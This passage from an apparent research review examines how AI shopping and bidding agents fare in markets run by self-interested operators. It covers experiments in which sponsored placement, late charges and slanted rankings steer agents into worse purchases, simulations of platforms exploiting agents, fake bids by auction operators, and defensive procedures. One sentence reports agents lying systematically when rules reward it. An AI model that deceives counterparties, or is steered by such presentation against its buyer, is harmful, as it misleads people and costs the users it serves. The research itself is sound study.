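In the general-retail marketplace, more reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate under slanted presentation from 51.7% at low effort to 90.0% at high effort. But in a larger catalogue of 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, the model at high effort found the best product in 90% of neutral trials and in none of the slanted ones. In all 50 slanted trials, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the basic requirements.

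The sales practices differed in strength. With GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort in the general-retail marketplace, each practice on its own had the following effect:

| Practice in use | Bought the best product |
|---|---|
| None | 100.0% |
| Scarcity and popularity cues | 98.3% |
| Late disclosure of charges | 83.3% |
| Preferential ranking | 75.0% |
| Sponsored placement | 63.3% |
| All eight together | 51.7% |

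The result for sponsored placement seems to conflict with the finding that agents dislike "Sponsored" labels, probably because Allouah and colleagues assigned labels and positions separately, while a sponsored product in CAVEAT also moved near the top of the page. In another CAVEAT test, moving one inferior product into such a slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60, even though agents had looked at it in 45 of 60 trials without the move. Prominence evidently affected how the agents judged the product as well as whether they saw it.

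These figures show how much damage steering can do when the operator's interests conflict with the buyer's, not how often real marketplaces mislead agents. Li and colleagues never let the slanted version favour the best product, and they used all eight practices at once in the main test. They left out false reviews and invented discounts, which some real sites use.

### Exploiting agents without an agreement

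Platforms and sellers can exploit the same weakness without discussing it. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a platform, six sellers and one AI shopping agent. The platform decides how much its ranking depends on sellers' payments instead of quality, which products get badges, and whether to display a decoy that makes another product look better. Each seller decides how heavily to tailor its description to the agent and how much to pay for prominence. The platform and sellers learn by trial and error which choices earn them more, while the agent follows a fixed rule:

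perceived value = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + effects of position, badges, descriptions and decoys.

Affonso ran 100 trials of 20,000 rounds and measured consumers' average gain, defined as the quality of the chosen product minus its price. The comparison market ranks by quality and has no tailored descriptions.

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' gain |
|---|---|
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
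| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When the platform ranks by quality, high-quality sellers benefit most from tailoring their descriptions because they earn more on each sale. Once positions are for sale, low-quality sellers can win sales by buying a high one, and tailored descriptions work best where the agent is most likely to notice them. Consumers lost 37.1% in total. The two effects separately add up to 17.4%, and the other 19.7 percentage points came from the platform and sellers learning at the same time.

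The sellers never communicate or agree on anything, so Affonso argues that competition law, which usually focuses on coordination, would be hard to apply to the harm to consumers. The platform has the most control over that harm. In a test with fixed ranking rules, sellers' tactics still helped consumers when payments had a weight of 0.67 in the ranking, and hurt them only when payments alone determined the ranking.

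The size of these losses depends on the simulated agent being barely sensitive to quality or price. Without the bias terms, the formula makes the agent only about 5% more likely to choose the best of the six products than the worst, while first place makes a product 3.7 times as likely to be chosen as an unfavoured middle position. Real agents are better at spotting large price differences. Tripling the weight on quality reduced the extra harm from joint learning to 10.6 points, but the agent still only weakly preferred good products. The simulation is therefore better evidence that such exploitation can arise without an agreement than of how large the losses would be.

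### When the platform chooses how AI helps

An accurate AI system doesn't guarantee a better purchase either. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a platform that chooses between two forms of AI, both with perfect information about the buyer's preferences. Under assistance, the AI recommends the two products that suit the buyer best, and the buyer picks one. Under delegation, the AI picks the best product and the buyer only approves the purchase.

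The market has three products, one each of high, middle and low quality. The platform hosts two of them and earns a commission only on their sales, but the AI can also find the third elsewhere. Buyers who compare products themselves give too much weight to whichever difference stands out, in price or quality.

Suppose a buyer values the three products at 10, 7 and 3. Without AI, it sees only the best product at a price of 6 and the worst at 2. The difference in quality stands out, so it buys the best product and gains 4. With AI, the assistant recommends the best product, now at 5.50, and the middle one at 3.20. The buyer would gain 4.50 from the best product, but the difference in price stands out, so it buys the middle one. It gains 3.80, less than it did without AI, even though the assistant ranked the products correctly and the best one became cheaper.

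Delegation avoids this mistake. Guo and colleagues find that, wherever the pricing equilibria they compare exist, no other AI design is better for the platform than delegation with the high- and middle-quality products hosted. The platform then earns a commission on the two most profitable products. But both the platform and consumers can still be worse off than under the platform's best design without AI, because sellers change their prices and some sales go to the product that the platform doesn't host.

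This result assumes that the delegated agent chooses accurately. The experiments show that a platform can influence the choice, so delegation may be more attractive to the platform and less safe for buyers than the model implies.

### An honest auction with a misled bidder

In the GPU auction, the operator can earn more by misleading a real agent than the 15.80 it collects with a fake bid. Suppose the third agent's job is worth 9 before a data-transfer charge of 4, so the slot is worth 5 to it. The operator discloses the charge only on a later page, as in the CAVEAT marketplaces, and the agent bids 9 before reading that page.

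The agents that bid 10 and 9 win and pay 8 each, so the operator collects 16 from the auction. The misled agent loses 3 once it has paid the charge, and the agent that values a slot at 8 gets nothing. The total gain falls from 18 to 15. A public record would show four real bids, the correct winners and the correct price.

A burned posted price doesn't prevent this. At a price of 6 with a slot for everyone who wants one, the market meets all three formal requirements, but the misled agent still buys and loses 1. The requirements take each agent's estimate of its own value as given. An operator that can influence that estimate, or decide which offers the agent sees, doesn't need to change the bids or payments.

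### What agents can do better than people

People also fall for sponsored slots and late charges, and many don't bid truthfully even when that is their best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied markets that assign places without prices. It found that rules that make honesty the best strategy work even better with language-model agents than with people. Where the rules rewarded lying, the agents lied systematically. Truthful rules may therefore matter more when the buyers are software agents than when they are people.

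An agent can also hand the bidding to a simple program. In a second-price auction, the program only needs to submit the agent's value. For pay-your-bid auctions, Khaleti and colleagues tested software that compared a model's chosen bid with the figures in its own reasoning and replaced suspicious bids with a calculator's answer. With reasoning limited to 768 tokens, the models recovered 84–100% of the calculator's lead on the eBay scenarios when they used this software, up from 42–85% without it. A fixed rule works the same way after a thousand auctions, but it still needs a correct value.

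A software agent can check every auction record and query ten marketplaces within a second for the price of the same GPU-hour. One operator's ranking then matters much less, provided the agent compares full prices instead of taking the first reply. Contacting more sellers isn't enough by itself. In the Magentic tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash messaged every business in its search results, but its purchases didn't improve as the list grew.

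A fixed procedure for choosing helps more. Li and colleagues made agents write down the user's requirements before browsing, and gave them a tool for checking whether they had searched enough and resolved any missing facts. In the large slanted catalogue, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from zero to 80%. Similar advice in the prompt raised it to only 13.3%, so the agents needed the procedure itself. In the smaller general-retail marketplace, the procedure raised the success rate of GPT-5.6-Terra, a weaker model, from 11.7% to 66.7%, but made each run take 2.6 times as long. The much smaller Qwen3.5-27B reached only 4.2%, so buyers with cheap agents may remain easy to steer even with the procedure.

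## What do the results imply for markets in compute, data and tasks?

In late 2026, most software that buys AI services requests a service, receives a price, and either pays or looks elsewhere. Several of the theorems are about operators who rig sealed auctions, so they describe markets that barely exist yet. But a posted price doesn't determine who gets the last GPU slot when three agents want it, or show whether a dataset or a finished job is any good.

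### What agents pay for

The best public records come from x402, a payment protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in May 2025. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) explains how it works. When an agent requests something from a seller's server, the server replies with a price and the web's long-unused code 402, "Payment Required". The agent then repeats the request with a signed payment authorisation. A third party called a facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain.

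By the third quarter of 2026, the blockchain analytics firm Chainalysis had counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents (Grigera Naón, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, 2026). Model inference was the largest category, followed by data and search services (FintecDaily, *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？*, 2026).

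These counts are weak evidence of how much agents buy, because an ordinary script leaves the same record as an agent. Hodge used data from TRM Labs, another analytics firm, and found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains. TRM then removed addresses paying themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which cut the total by about half, to $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that remainder looked like the work of agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million since May 2025.

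Even the looser of TRM's two tests counts only wallets that pay varying amounts. It would miss an agent that rented the same GPU slot at the same price every hour, so TRM's figures may be too low. Other estimates are also small. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's total volume at about $15.0 million after adjustments, and the data firm Bitquery attributes about $57,000 to agents on Base and Polygon in August 2026. With so little money at stake, honest behaviour by today's operators is weak evidence of how they would behave in a large market.

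A payment record also doesn't prove that the buyer got anything. EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps as Study Finds Base Payments Cannot Verify* (2026) describes a study of 136.7 million settlements on Base, which found that settlement totals offer little evidence that sellers delivered services.

### Who sets the prices

In an x402 sale, the seller sets the price and buyers don't bid. The facilitator just settles the payment, and Bitquery reports a fee on only one of the six blockchains it studied. The seller is in effect its own market operator, since it also chooses which buyers to serve. It could quote a higher price to an agent that seems to need the service badly. The agent could look up what other wallets paid, but the payment record wouldn't show what they bought.

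The cryptocurrency exchange OKX opened a marketplace for agents in June 2026. Builders list their agents and set prices, and agents can also post jobs for others, according to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026). Standard services charge per call, and complex jobs use escrow. The launch announcement, as The Block quotes it, mentions no commission.

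The posted jobs come closest to an auction. Sandmark's *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers* reports that agents bid on them. The agents talk to each other over end-to-end encrypted channels, according to Claude Marketplaces' *Okx Agent Task*, a directory's summary of the software. If bids travel only over those channels, the agent that posted the job sees them and OKX doesn't. But OKX also supplies the wallets that agents use to manage their identities, and its payment protocol covers quotes, metering, settlement and disputes, according to OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*. A single firm therefore designs most of the infrastructure that buyers and sellers rely on.

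Inference routers such as OpenRouter offer many sellers' models through one interface. Sellers post prices per token, and buyers don't bid. The router's power lies in being able to choose which seller handles a request. If a router kept 5% of what buyers spent, it would earn a third more by sending a request to a seller that charged $0.08 for it than to one that charged $0.06.

GPU rental is often less transparent. Dina (2026) writes in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that suppliers of Nvidia's H100 chip quote prices privately, so two companies can pay very different rates for the same capacity without knowing it. A supplier that rents out its own machines keeps the rent, so it gains directly from every price increase.

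The exchange company CME planned to make part of this market visible by listing two futures contracts on GPU rents, one for the H100 and one for the newer B200. Each contract would cover a month's rent for one GPU and settle in cash against an index published by Silicon Data. CME planned to start trading on 5 October 2026, subject to regulatory review. However, Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, would not approve the contracts by then.

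Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, observes that agents now have protocols for tools, payment and identity, but that none of them allocates scarce resources.

### Compute runs out at peak hours

The theorems fit compute better than data or tasks. When there is enough capacity for every buyer, a posted price can resist manipulation by buyers, by the operator and through side deals, provided the operator can't get the proceeds. When demand exceeds capacity, Chung and Shi's theorem applies, so no useful rule can be both truthful for buyers and side-contract-proof.

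Chung and Shi's theorem applies unchanged to a private marketplace, although they had blockchains in mind. A marketplace operator can do everything their block producer can, and it also computes the bills. If no rule can withstand the block producer, the same is true of the operator. Guarantees may not carry over, because a rule that stops a block producer may fail against an operator with more ways to cheat.

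When a posted price is too low for the demand, many markets serve whoever asks first. At a price of 4, the agents that value a slot at 10, 8 and 5 all want one of the two slots, and the two fastest get them. If the agent with the value of 10 is the slowest, the total gain is 13 instead of 18. An operator that hosts the agent with the value of 5 could let that agent's request arrive a millisecond early. This would favour an affiliate without changing any price, and the agents left out would struggle to tell it from a slow network connection.

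Financial exchanges have the same problem. Aldridge writes that processing each order on arrival sets off an expensive race for speed, and cites a study that found frequent races lasting microseconds on the London Stock Exchange. One proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction, which treats all orders from a short interval as simultaneous and clears them at a single price.

Batching would suit hour-long GPU slots, since an agent loses little by waiting a few seconds. It has a bigger drawback in share trading, where no new price can form between auctions. When Taiwan's stock exchange switched from batches to continuous trading in 2020, trading became more liquid for small and medium-sized companies. In a GPU market, the greater danger is that a batch auction brings back sealed bids. The operator can read the bids before it clears the batch, so it can again enter a fake bid of 7.90.

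An ascending auction avoids this only while the operator doesn't know how high the last bidder will go. An agent that pays from a wallet on a public blockchain gives away part of that information, because anyone can read the wallet's balance. Similarly, a firm that enforces an agent's spending limit has to know that limit. EconoTimes reports that Amazon Web Services, which sells computing capacity, has added budget controls to its payment service for agents. Agents would therefore be safer if the seller of the GPU slots didn't also manage their budgets.

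A supplier that privately quotes one agent 9.90 and charges another 7.90 takes as much as an operator that bills each auction winner separately. But the supplier hasn't broken any rule, because it never announced one, so a guarantee of credibility doesn't protect a buyer who negotiates alone.

### What a price index would change

A public index would help that buyer. An agent quoted 9.90 for a slot would know something was wrong if the index stood at 5. But futures on the index could give an operator a new reason to cheat.

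Suppose the GPU market makes up 1% of such an index, and its operator has bought futures covering 1,000 GPUs for a month. Fake bids that raise the market's price from 5 to 7.90 throughout the month would raise the index by 0.029. Over the month's 730 hours, the operator would gain about 21 per contract, or 21,000 in all. The same fake bids would bring in only about 4,200 in extra payments for the two slots.

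This would undermine settlement separation, which works only if the operator's fixed fee is its only income. How much one market could move the real index depends on how Silicon Data weights its sources and handles unusual prices. Banning operators from trading the futures would also reduce the danger, though an affiliate could trade for them.

### When many firms supply the slots

In a larger GPU market, sellers' costs are private too, and Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out making every worthwhile trade without a subsidy. Aldridge describes a well-known mechanism that the economist Preston McAfee published in 1992. It gives buyers and sellers reason to bid truthfully, needs no subsidy, and gives up at most one worthwhile trade, the least valuable one.

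Suppose the usual four agents face four sellers who each have one slot, at costs of 1, 3, 4 and 9. Three trades are worthwhile: 10 with 1, 8 with 3, and 5 with 4. The rule's first candidate price is the average of the pair that can't trade, 2 and 9. That average, 5.50, is more than the agent at 5 would pay, so the rule cancels the trade between 5 and 4 and uses those two numbers as prices. The two remaining buyers pay 5 each, the two remaining sellers receive 4 each, and the total gain is 14 out of a possible 15.

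That leaves 2 over, and if the operator keeps it, the operator has a reason to invent a seller. Suppose the fake seller asks 3.10. The trial price becomes the average of 2 and 4, which is 3. This is less than the fake seller asks, so the rule again cancels the third trade. The buyers still pay 5 each, but the real sellers now receive only 3.10 each, and the operator's share rises from 2 to 3.80. The fake seller never has to deliver a slot, because the rule cancels its trade. McAfee's rule therefore solves the problem of private costs only if someone other than the operator keeps the surplus or verifies that the sellers exist.

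### Data can go to every buyer

A seller can copy a dataset for another buyer at almost no cost, so buyers don't have to compete for a limited number of copies. The part of Chung and Shi's proof that depends on such competition therefore doesn't apply. But their zero-revenue result doesn't require scarcity, so an operator that takes a percentage of data sales can still profit from secret refunds.

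It is much easier for the operator to be credible when the good isn't scarce. Data can be copied without limit, so no agent's bid needs to affect another's price. If agents' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the operator maximises its average revenue by charging everyone 5, and it can't do better by lying about the price. A data market can therefore combine the three properties that a sealed auction of scarce slots can't.

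Some data sales to agents already look like this. Dune's *Market Data Feeds* says agents can query its blockchain data for $0.05 per credit without opening an account.

The price must be fixed before the operator learns what the buyers are willing to pay. At a price of 5, three of the usual four agents buy and the operator collects 15. If the operator could see the agents' values before setting the price, it would charge 8 and collect 16 from two agents. The agent that values a copy at 5 would then go without one, even though the copy costs nothing to make, and the total value lost from unserved agents would rise from 2 to 7.

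A server can answer only so many queries a second, so access to live data becomes scarce when too many trading agents request the same figure at once, even though the figure itself isn't scarce. The market then has to allocate limited capacity, as a compute market does.

### Exclusive data

Some buyers want an exclusive licence to data. Such a licence is a single item, so the full impossibility theorem applies to it. It is also harder to sell honestly than a GPU slot, because the buyer can't see whether the operator has sold the same data to someone else.

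Suppose four agents make sealed bids for an exclusive licence to a dataset, the highest two bids are 7 and 6, and the winner pays its own bid. The operator can tell the top two bidders that they each won and collect 13 instead of 7. Each receives the data and pays what it bid, so neither sees any sign of the second sale. Akbarpour and Li's proof that pay-your-bid auctions are credible assumes that the operator can't pass off a counterfeit as the real item, but a copy of a dataset is as good as the original. The pay-your-bid rule therefore loses its main advantage when the operator can copy what it sells. A buyer might discover the second sale if a rival started trading on the same information, but by then the data might be worthless.

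An agent may care who else buys even without a promise of exclusivity. Suppose a market forecast is worth 10 to agent A if only A has it and 4 if agent B has it too. For B, the corresponding values are 8 and 3. At a posted price of 5, A gains 5 if B stays out and loses 1 if B buys. B gains 3 if A stays out and loses 2 if A buys. Each agent's best choice depends on what the other does, so the posted price is no longer truthful in the usual sense.

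Selling only to A would be best, because it creates a value of 10, compared with 7 from selling to both. But after selling to A, the operator could earn up to 3 more by selling to B, which would reduce A's value by 6. Or it could charge A up to 6 for a promise not to sell to B, which A could not verify. An agent that buys nothing can also lose if its rival's copy puts it at a disadvantage, whereas the standard models assume that it neither gains nor loses.

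Chung and Shi's impossibility results still hold when the value of data to a buyer depends on who else owns it, because a market that accepts such buyers must also work when nobody cares who else buys. The guarantees for posted prices don't automatically carry over to such data, and it is an open question which of them could be re-established.

### Tasks are scarce for the sellers

When an agent posts a job, usually only one of the agents competing for it can get it. Crowding is therefore normal in task markets, while in compute markets it is only an occasional problem.

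Chung and Shi's argument also applies when sellers' costs take the place of buyers' values. If sellers always do best by stating their true costs, and the operator can't gain from a deal with any one seller, then the operator's margin can't depend on what any seller asks, for the same reason as before. If every seller asked so much that the buyer hired nobody, the margin would be zero. The margin must therefore be zero whatever the sellers ask.

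Next, suppose the market would hire a seller that asked for 3 if no other seller were available. Two sellers with costs of 2.90 arrive, and one loses. The operator can ignore the other seller and have the loser ask for 3. The loser then gains at least 0.10, and the operator loses nothing because its margin is zero either way. If the market picks winners by lottery, the argument requires more sellers and a limit on what the buyer will pay. Translated to task markets, the theorem means that a market can't be both truthful for sellers and proof against deals between the operator and one seller.

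Percentage commissions are more dangerous in a task market than in a GPU auction. The winner of a GPU auction wants a low price and the operator wants a high one, which limits what they can agree on. In a task market, the winning seller and an operator on commission both want a high price, so both gain if the operator excludes the runner-up by lowering its quality score or ignoring its bid.

Public payment records can prevent one kind of cheating, in which the operator tells the buyer the payment is 6 and the seller that it is 3. If the buyer pays through an escrow contract on a blockchain, both sides can see the amount. That protection weakens when an intermediary collects the buyer's money and pays the seller separately. Hodge found that when AI services regained their share of x402 payments in mid-2026, the money flowed through an agent-payment router rather than to a single storefront.

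### Who judges the work

Paying sellers what they ask is not enough to make the operator credible if quality scores depend on judgement, because the operator can profit by skewing the scores. Suppose two sellers ask for 4 and 7, and the operator earns a 10% commission. If the operator raises the score of the seller asking for 7 enough for that seller to win the sale, its commission rises from 0.40 to 0.70.

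According to Claude Marketplaces, OKX's software passes disputes to "evaluator" agents, which cast sealed votes and then reveal them. Sealing the votes keeps evaluators from copying one another but doesn't make them independent, so a seller also needs to know who chose them and who owns them.

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) go further with WWW.Serve, a network of language-model servers with no central operator. Servers earn credits by handling one another's requests, and the network more often selects those that put more credits at stake. It sends a small, random share of requests to two servers instead of one, and several others judge which answer is better. The losing server forfeits part of its stake, while the winner and the judges earn credits. In the researchers' analysis, low-quality servers gradually drop out. In their tests, the network performed nearly as well as central scheduling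 and sometimes better.

The design removes the operator, but a large participant could partly take its place. If one firm held a third of the stakes and the network drew three judges independently, that firm would control at least two of them about 26% of the time. Because the servers are anonymous, other participants might not realise that the judges had the same owner.

Reputation can also restrain an operator. Grigera Naón reports that about 90% of the active wallets in one part of Chainalysis's study received another deposit within 30 days, which suggests that many buyers will return. According to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*, OKX's marketplace gives each agent a portable reputation stored on a blockchain. If other markets accept that record, a seller can leave a dishonest operator without rebuilding its reputation. The theorems cover a single round,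 so they don't measure how much the threat of losing sellers restrains an operator.

### Which results carry over

In the table, "proved" means a published theorem covers the case, and "translation" means the proof of a published theorem carries over with small changes, such as replacing values with costs. "Conjecture" means the reasoning is plausible but has a gap.

| Result | Compute | Data | Tasks |
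|---|---|---|---|
| If a rule is truthful and side-contract-proof, the operator earns nothing from bids | Proved | Proved | Translation |
| Under scarcity, such a rule serves nobody | Proved, and matters at peak hours | Proved for exclusive access, but doesn't apply to unlimited copies | Translation, and matters for most jobs |
| A burned posted price resists buyers, the operator and side deals | Proved if there is a slot for everyone willing to pay | Proved for unlimited copies if buyers don't care who else has the data | Translation, if there is a job for every willing seller |
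| A sealed, truthful auction that maximises revenue isn't credible | Proved | Proved for exclusive access, but a posted price avoids it for unlimited copies | Translation |
| A pay-your-bid auction is credible | Proved for one slot if the operator's costs are public | False for exclusive access if the operator can secretly sell copies | Translation if price alone decides, but false if the operator scores quality |
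| If the operator may have any outside stake, a truthful market can't charge buyers | Proved | Proved | Conjecture |

The guarantees in the table apply only to markets with the protections described in the original work. For example, burning the price doesn't protect a compute market if the operator can let agents in without recording a sale.

### Two literatures that rarely meet

Little formal work combines AI agents with strategic operators. *Toward Web 4.0* warns that people who build agent systems on blockchains lack the theory to reason about incentive compatibility. Lovén and colleagues come closest to providing that theory for AI services, but their agents always know what a service is worth to them. Affonso's simulated shopping agent makes mistakes that the platform exploits, but it chooses from a ranking rather than bidding. Trivedi and colleagues model agents that bid for prompts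 on an honest platform.

AI agents could change the conclusions about strategic operators in either direction. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents make more market designs practical by making it easier to state preferences, verify identities and enforce contracts. Easier identity checks would make it harder for an operator to invent bidders. But easier enforcement helps an operator and a buyer hold each other to a secret deal, which makes the assumption of binding side contracts more realistic.

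Experiments could answer some of these questions sooner than theory. Researchers could let language-model agents trade through an operator that sometimes enters fake bids, then measure how often the agents notice and whether they start to bid less. Field data will be harder to get. The x402 record is public, but researchers can't analyze it the way they analyzed Amazon's spot prices unless each payment is linked to the service bought and the price quoted.
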